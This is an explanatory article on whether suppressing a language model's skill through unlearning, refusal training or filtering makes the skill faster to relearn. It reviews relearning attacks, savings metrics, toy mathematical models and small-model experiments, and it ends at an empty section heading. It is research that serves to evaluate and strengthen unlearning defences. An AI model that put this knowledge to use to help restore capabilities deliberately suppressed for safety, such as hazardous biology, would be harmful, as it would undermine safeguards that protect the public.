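# Can Suppressing a Capability Make It Easier to Relearn Later?

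## What "easier to relearn" means and how it is tested

AI developers sometimes want a trained model to lose something it has learned, such as a private person's details or how to make a biological weapon. Suppression is any training or edit meant to stop a model from showing a skill or piece of knowledge, whether or not the change erases it. Relearning is further training that restores some or all of a suppressed skill. The skill often comes back quickly, and there are competing explanations. Suppression may only hide the knowledge, or it may change the model in a way that makes the skill easier to relearn. The speed may also be partly an artifact of how researchers measure it.

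A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, often billions of numbers, which training adjusts in small steps. At each step, the training program measures the model's error on a batch of examples (the loss), calculates how changing each weight would affect that error (the gradient), and moves the weights in the direction that reduces it. Pretraining repeats this process over a very large, general body of data, and fine-tuning then continues it from the resulting weights on a smaller, narrower set. Most suppression is done by fine-tuning, as is relearning.

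### How developers suppress a skill

Unlearning is suppression applied after training to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The forget set is the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set is data on which performance should stay the same. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal result as a model that behaves like one retrained from scratch without the forget set.

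Gradient ascent is the simplest method. It reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the forget set at each step, so the model gives that text less and less probability. The loss has no upper limit, so a long run can wreck the model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget-set answers as bad examples and trains the model to make them less likely than the original model did. Its updates shrink as an answer's probability falls, which makes it more stable than gradient ascent.

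Representation misdirection (RMU) works on activations, the intermediate values a network computes as it processes text. It pushes the activations for forget-set text toward a scaled random vector and keeps those for retain-set text near their old values. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) applies the RMU loss at the middle layer and trains only that layer and the two before it. Circuit breaking is a similar method. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used it to train small add-on matrices that turn the activations for harmful text at right angles to the original model's.

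Refusal training fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with replies that decline them. It targets the model's behavior, not the underlying knowledge. Deletion removes parts of the network, usually by setting the chosen weights to zero, but the right parts are difficult to find. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method called Selective Gradient Masking that addresses this by steering the target knowledge into designated parameters, which developers can then delete.

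Filtering, the preventive alternative, removes text on the topic from the training data so that the model never learns the skill. O'Brien and colleagues searched every document for terms from a blocklist, and in one version of their pipeline they sent some of the flagged documents to a trained classifier for a second decision. Token-level filtering hides only individual words or pieces of words and keeps the rest of the document.

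### Three different claims

"Easier to relearn" can mean that a suppressed model needs less training to acquire the skill than a never-trained model (a comparable model trained without the forget set). The training saved is called savings. The phrase can also mean that the relearned model scores higher than the original model did before suppression, which is called overshoot. Sometimes it also implies that the suppression itself, rather than leftover knowledge, caused the faster relearning or the higher score.

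These claims need different evidence. In one experiment in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), the language model Yi-6B scored 78.90 on the forget set before gradient-ascent unlearning, 0.00 after it and 78.21 after relearning. The model recovered almost completely but did not overshoot its original score. We can't tell from these scores whether there were also savings, because that depends on how a never-trained model would have done with the same relearning data.

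Savings can also arise without suppression. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech-recognition models on German and then switched them abruptly to French, to imitate children adopted into another country. The models soon lost their German, but when retrained on it, they reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models trained only on French. Their advantage over models trained on English and then French was 12.8%, so it was not just a general benefit of having learned another language early. Swapping the network's earliest layers with those of a French-only model shrank the gap more than swapping later layers did. The training never aimed to suppress German, which faded because the data changed. Leftover knowledge is therefore enough to produce savings, and fast relearning alone is not evidence that suppression has a special effect.

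Overshoot has a similar weakness. Relearning is extra training on the topic, and extra training might have raised the original model's score too.

### Four models, of which most studies test two

A design that could separate these causes crosses two conditions: whether the model learned the skill, and whether it went through suppression.

| | No suppression | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Skill learned | Original model | Suppressed model |
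| Skill never learned | Never-trained model | Never-trained model given the same suppression training |

All four models then get the same relearning, with identical data, step count and settings. If the never-trained model that went through suppression learns faster than the plain never-trained model, the suppression training must have helped, because neither model had any earlier knowledge of the skill. If the suppressed model that once had the skill learns faster still, the difference comes from that earlier learning. The original model also gets the extra training, even though it already has the skill, because its final score shows how much of any overshoot comes from additional practice.

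The design has two complications. First, the contrastive-feature explanation holds that suppression sharpens the internal features that distinguish the target, but it may only be able to sharpen features a model already has. If so, a never-trained model would gain nothing from suppression, and the effect would look like leftover knowledge if judged by step counts alone. Final scores for all four models would help, because suppression would raise the scores in the top row of the table but not those in the bottom row. Second, gradient ascent exposes a never-trained model to the text it is supposed never to have seen, even though it pushes the model away from that text.

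Most relearning studies fall in the top row. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares the original, unlearned and relearned versions of a model. To guard against the objection that the model learned the answers from the relearning data, the study uses data that does not contain them. In one test, an unlearned model could again produce the name "Hermione Granger" after fine-tuning on Harry Potter text from which every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" had been removed. This is good evidence that the model had retained some knowledge of the name, but it does not show whether suppression made recovery faster. The method also suits isolated facts better than broad skills, which a model can improve by training on related material.

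Adding a model that was never trained on the forgotten data takes more work. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) builds one carefully by training a model on invented facts, then replaying the identical stream of training data without the forget-set facts. Including such a model can change the conclusion. In *UNO* (2025), image generators that had unlearned a class of pictures, and a generator retrained without that class, all received 50 update steps on a handful of examples. Every unlearned model then produced less of the forgotten class than the retrained one when the pictures were handwritten digits, but more when they were celebrity faces. These were single runs, though the control was the same in both cases. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) also runs its relearning tests on a model trained only on the retain set.

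Few studies apply suppression training to a model that never learned the capability. *PruneForget* (2026), a study of vision models, comes close by retraining a model without the forget set and then pruning it (deleting weights), but it uses that model as a reference for accuracy. O'Brien and colleagues include all four models needed for the comparison. They trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data, with and without circuit breaking, and the filtered model stands in for one that never learned the biology in question. Their purpose was to combine two defenses. They report that adding circuit breaking to a filtered model might slightly improve its resistance to fine-tuning, which is the opposite of what one would expect if suppression sped up learning. This result covers one family of methods in one domain, and the filter may have let some of the knowledge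 through.

### Savings and what the number depends on

The idea of measuring memory by relearning comes from the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 published experiments on how long he needed to learn lists of nonsense syllables and then to learn them again after a delay. A day later he saved about a third of the original time. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, repeated the work with one subject, who spent 70 hours on the lists, and obtained a similar curve. For a model, the same measure is:

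savings = 1 − (steps to relearn / steps to learn first)

A value of 0 means earlier learning gave no advantage, 0.5 means relearning took half as long as the original learning, and 1 means the skill was never lost. The value is negative if relearning took longer.

Ebbinghaus could measure first learning and relearning in the same person. A language model's first learning is mixed in with the rest of pretraining, so a fair comparison requires putting a model that never learned the capability through the same fine-tuning. Some studies use a looser baseline. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on an artificial grammar with four levels of rules, continued training on text that used only half of the rules, and then returned to the full grammar. They compared the relearning time with the time a network starting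 from random weights needed to learn. Provided the restricted training had not gone on too long, the networks relearned the missing rules faster than the random network at the three higher levels. They were slower at the lowest level. But the random network had to learn the whole grammar, including the half that the other networks had kept practicing, so part of the speedup is unrelated to the suppressed rules.

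An example with invented numbers shows how much the target score matters. Two models start at 25% on a four-choice test, the score expected from guessing. The training steps each model needs to reach various scores are as follows.

| Target score | Never-trained model | Suppressed model | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 200 steps | 20 steps | 0.90 |
| 60% | 600 steps | 240 steps | 0.60 |
| 70% | 1,000 steps | 700 steps | 0.30 |
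| 75% | 1,600 steps | 1,760 steps | −0.10 |

Each model has only one training run here, and the savings range from 0.90 to below zero depending on the target chosen. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, show when savings do not depend on the target. Suppose memory strength grows at a constant rate *v*, so that learning for a time *L* builds a strength of *vL*. If a fraction *f* of it survives the delay, relearning for a time *R* has to make up the rest: *vL* = *fvL* + *vR*. Savings, 1 − *R*/*L*, then equal *f* whatever the target. Ebbinghaus's own data fit this assumption of constant growth very well. Neural networks generally do not learn at a constant rate (the grammar networks of Luo and colleagues, for instance, learned in stages with plateaus in between), so savings of 0.60 do not mean that 60% of the knowledge survived.

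Savings also depend on the score at which relearning starts. Suppose weaker suppression had left the model in the example at 40%, the score it otherwise reached after 20 steps of relearning. It would then need 220 steps to reach 60%, for savings of 0.63. But the never-trained model takes 200 of its 600 steps to reach 40%. If both models are counted from 40%, savings are 1 − 220/400, or 0.45, and the rest of the 0.63 reflects a head start that was visible before relearning began. Savings can also understate how much knowledge remains. Gradient ascent can make correct answers less likely than they would be for a model that never saw the data. If the suppressed model needed 150 extra steps to climb back to 25%, its savings at 60% would fall to 0.35, even though it retained just as much knowledge. Luo and colleagues give this explanation for their result at the lowest level of the grammar, where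 a random network learns the rules almost at once but the suppressed network first has to undo the suppression. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) addresses the problem by comparing unlearning methods at points where their forget-set accuracy is nearly identical.

Machine-unlearning researchers took up relearning time as an indirect measure of how much information a model still holds. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, turned it into a ratio called the anamnesis index:

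anamnesis index = relearning steps of the unlearned model / learning steps of the retrained model

Both counts run until the model comes within a set margin of the original model's accuracy on the forget set. One minus the index is the savings relative to a never-trained model. Two of Chundawat and colleagues' methods, applied to an image classifier that had to forget one class, scored 0.81 and 0.11, or savings of 0.19 and 0.89. The margin is there because some unlearned models regained much of their accuracy in very few steps and then took very long to regain the rest, as in the invented table. The ratio is unstable when the denominator is small. Two other networks received values of 211 and 212, which Chundawat and colleagues call anomalous, since the retrained model had reached the target within a single pass through the data. *DETER* (2026) applies a similar ratio to language models,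 counting fine-tuning tokens and using a filtered model for the denominator.

Relearning convergence delay measures recovery without a target score. In *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, Tran and Woo take the model's error on the forget set at each relearning step, subtract the error of a model fully trained on that data, and add up the differences over a fixed number of steps. A large total means slow recovery. The measure uses the whole learning curve, but it is even more sensitive to the starting point, because a model that begins with a very high error accumulates a large total even if it recovers fast. Results also depend on the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). Tran and Woo found that adding noise to the weights during unlearning delayed relearning in image classifiers under plain gradient descent, but was associated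 with faster relearning in an image generator retrained with Adam, a more elaborate optimizer.

All of these measures depend on the relearning budget, which is the data, training steps and tuning that the test allows. Yoon and colleagues reexamined a benchmark that compared relearning datasets after one pass through each, so larger datasets got more training steps. Recovery also sometimes peaked partway through training and then declined. When they gave each dataset the same number of steps and used the peak score, much of the reported difference between datasets disappeared.

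Slow relearning can also be a sign of damage. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports relearning attacks on eleven suppressed versions of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Some versions recovered little of the forgotten material because their general behavior had already collapsed. A model in that state may be slow to learn anything, so low savings are hard to interpret without also testing how fast the same model learns an unrelated skill it never had.

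## Why suppression might speed up later learning

Suppression can damage a network's internal signal for when a skill applies, or leave that signal intact and change how the network responds to it. How quickly the skill returns depends on both the signal and the response, and a model with one internal signal and one trainable weight is enough to show how.

### A model with one feature

A feature is a pattern in a network's activations that tracks something about the input, such as whether a question is about virology. Suppose that questions calling for the skill activate a feature of strength *a*, which stays fixed during training. A trainable weight *w* multiplies the feature to give a logit, *z* = *aw*, and the logit determines the probability that the model shows the skill:

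probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, a logit of 2 to 88% and a logit of −3 to 5%.

Training the model to show the skill reduces the loss log(1 + e^(−z)), and the gradient of this loss pushes the weight up at a rate of a / (1 + e^z). Since the logit is *a* times the weight, it rises *a* times as fast:

dz/dt = a² / (1 + e^z)

Feature strength enters twice because a stronger feature produces a larger gradient and also makes each change in the weight count for more. The denominator grows as the model improves, so learning slows down. Integrating the equation gives the time needed to move from a starting logit *z*₀ to a target *z*₁:

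time = [(z₁ − z₀) + (e^z₁ − e^z₀)] / a²

The units are arbitrary (training steps multiplied by the learning rate), so only comparisons between times matter.

### Knowledge left behind

According to the residual-knowledge explanation, suppression lowers the logit but leaves the feature at its old strength. A never-trained model starts at a neutral logit, but its feature may be weak. The table shows how long three models take to reach a logit of 2.

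| Model | Feature strength *a* | Starting logit | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 1 | −3 | 12.3 |
| Never trained, weak feature | 0.1 | 0 | 839 |
| Never trained, feature already present | 1 | 0 | 8.4 |

The suppressed model starts much further from the target, yet it gets there 68 times as fast as the never-trained model with the weak feature, for savings of 0.985. Against the never-trained model that already has the feature, its savings are −0.47, because both learn at the same rate and the suppressed model starts further away. Relearning after suppression can therefore be faster or slower than first learning, even when suppression does not change the underlying feature. In this example, the suppressed model reaches the target sooner only if the never-trained model's feature strength is below about 0.82.

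Deep suppression adds little to the relearning time. When the logit is far below zero, the denominator is close to 1, so each further unit of depth adds about one unit of time, and a model pushed down to −6 needs 15.4 units to reach the target. Suppressing the skill that far can take much longer. If the developer trains the model to withhold the skill, using the same kind of loss, moving the logit from 2 to −3 takes 25 units and moving it from −3 to −6 takes another 386. Gradient ascent avoids this slowdown because it runs the learning equation backward. It moves the logit from 2 to −3 in 12.3 units, the same time relearning takes to move it back to 2.

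A model never trained on a capability can still pick up much of the underlying feature from other data. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models on full games but excluded replies to check from the training loss. A model with 64 million parameters then gave about half its probability to moves that ignored the check. Yet in positions with at least two legal replies, its highest-ranked legal reply matched the player's move 64% of the time, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% by chance. When replies to check were added back to the loss, the first million tokens of training shifted a third of the probability away from moves that ignored the check, but did not change the ranking of the legal replies. This is roughly what we would expect if training only had to adjust the weight on an existing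 feature.

The advantage of having once learned a skill varies accordingly. In chess, Marosi and Antal found that never-trained models needed 5 to 20 times more tokens than models that had learned the skill and lost it, starting from the same probability of a legal move. In the one-feature model, that corresponds to a feature roughly 2 to 4.5 times as strong as in the never-trained models. For subject–verb agreement in web text, the ratio was 0.8 to 2.7, although the removal methods had not reduced the skill to the never-trained level. The 14.3% saving that Plantinga and colleagues measured for German would correspond to a feature 8% stronger, if both speech models started relearning from the same score.

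Test scores depend on a model's logits and can fail to show differences in its features. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) compares unlearning methods and reports that the method closest to a retrained model on standard accuracy had features on the forget set that differed most from the retrained model's. That method also had one of the largest accuracy gaps after partial relearning.

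What remains may also be less than the knowledge itself. A model that once learned a fact has practiced answering the question, and that practice alone could speed up relearning. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) compares associations that a model had learned and partly lost with ones it had never learned, while matching exposure. The model learned the partly lost ones faster, with an advantage of 0.177 nats (a logarithmic unit of probability). The advantage was almost as large, 0.171 nats, over a model that had practiced the same query with a wrong answer. This suggests that the advantage was mostly specific to the right answer, although the wrong answer may have interfered with relearning and inflated the second figure.

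### A sharper feature

Unlearning researchers have offered a contrastive-feature explanation for overshoot, in which suppression can also strengthen the feature itself. Training should lower the logit on the forget set while leaving the model's outputs on the retain set unchanged. Suppose the feature has strength *a* on forget-set inputs and *b* on retain-set inputs. Lowering its weight by one unit lowers the forget-set logit by *a* and the retain-set logit by *b*, so each unit of suppression shifts the retain-set logit by *b*/*a*. If training can change the feature as well as the weight, it can reduce this side effect by raising *a* or lowering *b*. If *a* rises, relearning can then use the stronger feature to raise the forget-set logit again.

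If *a* rises to 1.2 while the logit falls to −3, relearning takes 12.3/1.44, or 8.6 units. That is 31% less than without the sharpening, but slightly more than the 8.4 units for a never-trained model with the feature at its original full strength. The feature would have to grow by more than 21% to make up for the low starting point.

However, a network can also distinguish the two datasets by lowering *b* without raising *a*. Lowering *b* protects the retain set but does not speed up relearning.

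Suppression may even weaken the feature before it strengthens it. While the weight is positive, shrinking *a* helps to bring the logit *aw* down. A larger *a* helps only once the weight has turned negative. If gradient descent trains both, it keeps *a*² − *w*² constant, which makes the path easy to calculate. Starting from *a* = 2 and *w* = 1, the feature weakens to 1.73 by the time the logit reaches 0. It is back at 2 when the logit reaches −2, and at 2.20 when the logit reaches −3. In this example, suppression sharpens the feature only after it has pushed the model as far below neutral as the original training had pushed it above. (Other starting values give different paths, and if the weight starts out larger than the feature, the feature itself changes sign.)

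Some methods deliberately separate the internal representations of forget-set and retain-set inputs. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) adds a training term that reduces their overlap, so that unlearning does less damage to the capabilities the model should keep. If the contrastive-feature explanation is right and the term strengthens the forget-set feature, relearning should be faster with the term than without it.

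### The overtraining reversal argument

Animal experiments offer a possible precedent. Some animals that keep practicing a discrimination task long after mastering it adapt faster when the rewarded choices are swapped than animals that stopped at mastery. In *Do Mice Grok?*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024) attribute this "overtraining reversal effect" to extra practice aligning the animals' features more closely with the task, since the same features serve the reversed task. Suppression similarly trains a model to separate the forget set from the retain set, and relearning then reverses its response to the forget set.

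The argument can be put mathematically. Let *y* be the list of correct labels, each +1 or −1, and let *K* be a matrix that records how similar the network's features are for every pair of training examples. If the network keeps its features fixed and trains only its readout (the weights that turn features into an answer) on the reversed labels −*y* with a squared-error loss, then after time *t*:

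loss = yᵀ exp(−2Kt) y

In the simplest case, *Ky* = λ*y*, where λ measures how well the features align with the labels. The loss then shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt), so better alignment makes learning faster. The labels appear twice in the formula, so reversing their sign makes no difference. For a single example in the one-feature model, *K* is *a*².

The formula leaves out some of what happens in suppression. It assumes that the network's output starts at zero, but a network that still gives its old answers starts with twice the error on every example, and therefore four times the squared loss. It needs an extra (ln 2)/λ units of time to make up for that, just as a suppressed model has to make up for its low starting logit. Kumar and colleagues also take the better alignment from earlier work on feature learning rather than deriving it. Their calculation compares a trained network with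 a randomly initialized one, and they extend the result by analogy to longer and shorter training. For suppression, the relevant comparison is between a suppressed model and the same model before suppression, which already has good features.

The experimental support is also limited. Kumar and colleagues demonstrated faster reversal in a small artificial network by flipping the labels and retraining only the readout. They compared it with a network that had random features and could not reach a low test error by training its readout alone. A random network that could train all its layers would have been a stronger comparison. Brain recordings from four mice support the idea that features can improve after behavior stops changing. During 18 days of practice after the mice had mastered an odor task, their neural responses to target and non-target odors kept separating. But the recordings covered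 only about 15 to 20 neurons per mouse each day and did not include a reversed task. Researchers also disagree about whether the reversal effect holds across species and tasks.

### Why relearning some facts can restore others

Relearning data often covers only part of what a model has lost, but training on it may improve the rest too. Older research on small networks offers a geometric reason, which extends the residual-knowledge explanation from individual features to the position of all the weights together.

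In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) taught a network 100 random pairings of ten-digit binary patterns, then disrupted this learning by teaching it five new pairs. When they retrained the network on 50 of the original pairs, the other 50 at first improved almost as much, even though the pairs were unrelated. The result held even when they retrained only ten pairs.

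A network with two weights and a linear output shows why. Its weights can be treated as the coordinates of a point. All the settings that give the right answer for one association lie on a straight line, and those for another association lie on a different line, so both answers are right only where the lines cross. Forgetting moves the point away from the crossing in a random direction. Retraining on one association moves the point straight toward that association's line, which more often than not also brings it closer to the other line.

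For example, let association A have the input (1, 0) and association B the input (0.6, 0.8), and measure the weights from the crossing point. If forgetting shifts the weights by (1, 1), the squared error on A is 1. Relearning B moves the weights to (0.16, −0.12), the nearest point on B's line, and the error on A drops to 0.03. If forgetting instead shifts the weights by (1, −1), relearning B moves them to (1.12, −0.84), and the error on A rises from 1 to 1.25. The drop in the first case is almost four times the rise in the second.

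*Free-Lunch Learning* (Stone and Jupp, 2007) mathematically analyzes linear networks that forget through random noise in their weights. With two weights and two randomly chosen associations, relearning one association improves the other with probability 0.68. In a network with *n* weights, relearning *n*₂ associations reduces the error on the remaining ones by a fraction *n*₂/*n* on average. With 100 weights, relearning 50 of 100 associations therefore removes, on average, half the error on the other 50. Learning 50 new associations instead helps less, so the benefit does not come from generalization alone.

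The fraction *n*₂/*n* would be tiny for a language model (one in a million with a billion weights and a thousand relearned facts), so this mechanism alone could not explain a broad recovery. Overlap between inputs can make the effect much larger. The patterns of zeros and ones in Hinton and Plaut's experiment have many ones in common. In their analysis of a simple linear network, retraining on one such association initially improves another by a quarter as much as direct retraining would, whatever the size of the network. These effects add up, so retraining 50 of 100 associations should at first help the other 50 by 94% as much as it helps the retrained ones. The benefit declines as retraining continues.

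Even training on an unrelated task can improve performance on a forgotten one for a while. Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, picture the weights after forgetting as a random point on a sphere around the old solution. In a space with many dimensions, a straight path from that point toward an unrelated solution almost always passes through the inside of the sphere first, and so comes closer to the old solution. Their simulations showed a weaker effect. When learning another task had caused the forgetting, one pass through a new task improved performance on the old one in 241 of 380 runs, but the share fell below half after the fifth pass. When random noise had caused the forgetting, performance improved in 248 of 380 runs after one pass, and the share stayed above half for all 50 passes. All the runs used the same original task, so they were not fully independent.

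The way a network forgets can reverse the result. Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, shrank all the weights toward zero instead of adding noise, and proved that relearning some associations then makes the others worse on average. Shrinking weakens every answer in the same proportion. Relearning one group of associations restores only the part of the weights that serves that group, which adds unrelated output to the other group's answers.

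Suppression pushes a whole set of answers in a chosen direction, unlike random noise or uniform shrinking. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) propose that standard unlearning creates a shared inhibitor, which relearning any part of the forget set can switch off. They illustrate this with a classifier that uses a grid of 144 fixed features to distinguish clusters of points from a uniform background. After it had learned two groups of clusters, A and B, they trained it to label both as background, and its accuracy on A fell from 1.00 to 0.02. Relearning B alone raised accuracy on A to 0.93. When they instead unlearned A first while preserving B, and then unlearned both, relearning B raised accuracy on A to only 0.30.

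The features in this classifier cannot change, so sharpening cannot explain the recovery. Some of the recovery may be ordinary generalization, since A recovered less when the researchers placed the groups farther apart. Measuring how much would require a classifier that had never learned A.

### Predictions that separate the explanations

Both explanations may be partly right, but they lead to different predictions in the comparisons below. The figures come from the one-feature model.

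| Comparison | Feature unchanged (residual knowledge) | Feature sharpened (contrastive) |
|---|---|---|
| Never-trained model, with and without suppression training | Slightly slower with it: 851 units against 839 | Faster with it: about 590 against 839 |
| Logit pushed to −6 instead of −3 | Slower: 15.4 units against 12.3 | Faster if the feature grows enough |
| Relearned model against an original model with the same extra training | Never overtakes the original | Overtakes it after 28 units |

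The first row applies the same amount of gradient ascent that takes the original model's logit from 2 to −3. In a never-trained model with a feature strength of 0.1, the logit moves only from 0 to −0.06. If the feature stays the same, learning the skill then takes 12 units longer. If the suppression training strengthens the feature by a fifth, learning takes about 590 units. A clear speedup would favor the contrastive-feature explanation, as long as exposure to the forget set did not cause it. Finding no speedup would be weaker evidence against it, since the model may have had no feature to sharpen.

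If suppression never sharpens features, stronger suppression can only slow relearning. It adds a little time by lowering the starting logit, and a lot if it damages the feature, since halving the feature strength *a* quadruples the time. Luo and colleagues found that relearning slowed with longer suppression in their grammar networks even while the suppressed rules' representations were still intact, which is consistent with a falling logit. Under the contrastive-feature explanation, stronger suppression could speed up relearning, but only if the feature strengthens enough to make up for the lower starting logit. A model with a feature strength of 1.2 at a starting logit of −3 would need more than 1.34 at −6 to relearn sooner. Measuring only total relearning time could therefore miss real sharpening. Timing both models from the same score avoids this, because any remaining difference in this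 calculation comes from feature strength.

Any suppressed model in this calculation will exceed the original logit of 2 if relearning continues long enough. After 28 units, a suppressed model with an unchanged feature reaches 3.1, but the original model reaches 3.5 with the same extra training. A suppressed model with a feature strength of 1.2 catches up with the original at that point and leads afterward. A short test could therefore miss sharpening of this size, because the suppressed model overtakes the original only late in relearning.

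## Small models trained with and without the skill

Testing these predictions requires a model that was never trained on the skill. Such a model is hard to find among large language models, because nobody knows everything their training data contained. Researchers who train small models from scratch choose all the data, so they can make a second model that differs little from the first except that it never learned the skill.

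### Skills that revive after fine-tuning

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They trained transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with about 3 million parameters on strings of letters. One task was to count how often "a" occurred among the last 40 letters. They then fine-tuned the models to count "b" instead. In some runs, the fine-tuning strings always contained exactly one more "b" than "a", so a model could get the right answer by counting "a" as before and adding one. Models that had rarely practiced counting "b" in pretraining took this shortcut, and they stopped giving the right answer for "a".

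The model retained its ability to count "a". When fine-tuning had used a small learning rate (which sets the size of each training step), deleting 5 to 15 neurons improved the answers for "a", and a simple classifier could still read the number of "a"s from the model's activations. Jain and colleagues call the adjustment learned in fine-tuning a "wrapper" around the old skill. A limited change to the weights may also be enough to restore a skill in larger models. Yoon and colleagues restored unlearned material faster by training only small add-on matrices (LoRA) than by retraining all the weights.

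Retraining on "a" brought the skill back within 100 to 1,000 steps if the model had practiced "b" often in pretraining, and in about 3,000 steps if it had not. A comparison model that had learned to count "b" but never "a" needed 4,500 steps, and learned the skill only at the larger of two learning rates. Relearning therefore took about a third fewer steps than the comparison model needed in the slow case, and far fewer in the fast case.

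The same study ran a more realistic test on 91-million-parameter language models trained on children's stories. The models learned to include a plot twist when instructed to. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned them on stories without twists, some of which came with the instruction to include one, so the models learned to ignore that instruction. They then retrained these models, and a control model whose pretraining data had contained no twists, on stories that all had twists. They used a classifier to count how many of the generated stories contained a twist.

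| Relearning steps | Suppressed model | Never-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

Both models start from the same score, so the suppressed model's lead at 30 and 300 steps means it improved faster. The lead is gone by 3,000 steps. The samples seem to have been tiny, though. Nearly all the percentages published for this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests about 16 stories per measurement. If so, the gap at 30 steps is nine stories against five. The models' loss on twist stories is better evidence. In the suppressed models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control model never reached.

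### A grammar that loses half its rules

Luo and colleagues tracked how long a hidden skill lasts in their grammar networks as the narrower training continues, for up to 10 million steps. Their grammar builds strings from the top down, replacing each symbol with a pair of lower-level symbols until only letters remain. The example below uses two levels instead of four.

| Symbol | Rule kept | Rule deleted |
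|---|---|---|
| P | X Y | X X |
| Q | Y X | Y Y |
| X | a b | c d |
| Y | b a | d c |

A string starts from P or Q. For example, P can become X Y, X can become "cd" and Y can become "ba", which gives "cdba". All the rules together produce 16 strings, while the kept rules produce only "abba" and "baab". A network trained further on those two will soon stop producing "cd", but it may still recognize "cd" as another way of writing X. We can test this by giving it "cd" and checking what it predicts next. If it still treats "cd" as X, it will predict "ba", just as it does after "ab". If it has lost the rule, it cannot distinguish "cd" from "dc", which is followed by "ab".

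The real grammar had 24 symbols at each level and, in the main experiment, six rules per symbol. It could produce about 11 trillion 16-letter strings. The 12.6-million-parameter network was pretrained on 128 million of them, so it had to learn the rules rather than memorize strings. Luo and colleagues then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol and continued training on strings produced by the remaining rules, without adding a penalty for using the deleted ones.

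The share of deleted rules in the network's output soon fell from about half to nearly zero at every level, starting with the lowest. Each level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below (the square root of the number of rules kept). In pretraining, the third and fourth levels had each taken about six times as long to learn as the level below. Luo and colleagues think fine-tuning is quicker because the network reuses its existing features instead of rebuilding the hierarchy.

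Those features lasted far longer than the behavior. The researchers swapped a kept rule in the context for a deleted one with the same meaning and compared the network's activations. The two sets stayed almost identical until the network had trained for orders of magnitude longer than it took to stop producing deleted rules. They then began to diverge at about the same time at all three levels measured. Until then, the network could still predict a correct continuation from a context containing deleted rules.

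The two kinds of forgetting also respond differently to the learning rate, η:

steps until the behavior disappears ∝ 1/η

steps until the representations disappear ∝ 1/η²

The optimizer Adam changes each weight by roughly η per step, regardless of the gradient's size. If the steps all point the same way, a weight moves about ηt in *t* steps, so covering a distance *d* takes about *d*/η steps. If their directions are random, most of the movement cancels and the weight moves only about η√t, so covering the same distance takes about (*d*/η)² steps. The loss of behavior follows the first pattern and the loss of representations follows the second, so a learning rate ten times smaller delays the loss of behavior tenfold and the loss of representations a hundredfold. Luo and colleagues tested three learning rates spanning a factor of ten, and the curves lined up as these formulas predict.

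So the training signal removes the behavior, while the accumulated noise of millions of updates erodes the knowledge behind it. A further experiment supports this. When the researchers changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down letters that were already very unlikely, the use of deleted rules leveled off at a small value, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before. Pulling the weights back toward their pretrained values slowed the decay, and a strong enough pull prevented it for the whole run without bringing the behavior back. A short run at a low learning rate is therefore the worst combination for developers trying to suppress a skill, because it hides the skill but leaves the underlying knowledge almost intact.

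To test relearning, Luo and colleagues copied the network at many points during fine-tuning and trained each copy on the full grammar again. They counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of the rules used at a given level, close to the normal 50%. At first, the three higher levels came back faster than in a randomly initialized network, and the lowest level came back more slowly. The advantage was greatest at the top level, which was the only one that still came back faster from the last copy, made after the representations had decayed. The relearning curves show one seed, meaning one random draw of the grammar and starting weights, whereas most of the other measurements average three or four.

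The fine-tuned network's practice on the kept rules may account for much of this pattern, because a random network has to learn the lower levels before the top one. That alone could explain why the fine-tuned network was still ahead on the top level at the end. A network trained only on the kept rules from the start would be a fairer control.

### A bilingual model and one that never saw French

Luo and colleagues used a control of this kind in a second experiment. They trained a transformer with about 34 million parameters for 100,000 steps on documents that switched at random between English and French, then continued on English alone. Well before step 100 of this second phase, the model had almost stopped writing French when generating freely. They then retrained copies from steps 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 on bilingual text and tracked their loss on French sentences. The controls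 included a model pretrained only on English.

The copy from step 100 returned to the original model's level of French almost immediately. The copies from step 1,000 onward took far longer, nearly as long as the English-only model. Most of the advantage therefore disappeared within 1,000 steps, which is 1% of the length of pretraining, although a test of the model's writing would have found hardly any French at step 100 or step 1,000. The English-only model learned French faster than a random network did, so using the random network as the baseline would mean wrongly attributing the difference between them to leftover French.

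The experiment used several pretraining seeds but only one fine-tuning run for each language. The quick recovery from step 100 may also partly reflect a head start, because the relearning test measured loss on French sentences that followed other French sentences. A model that no longer writes French unprompted can still predict French text fairly well after reading some.

### Matching the outputs of a never-trained model

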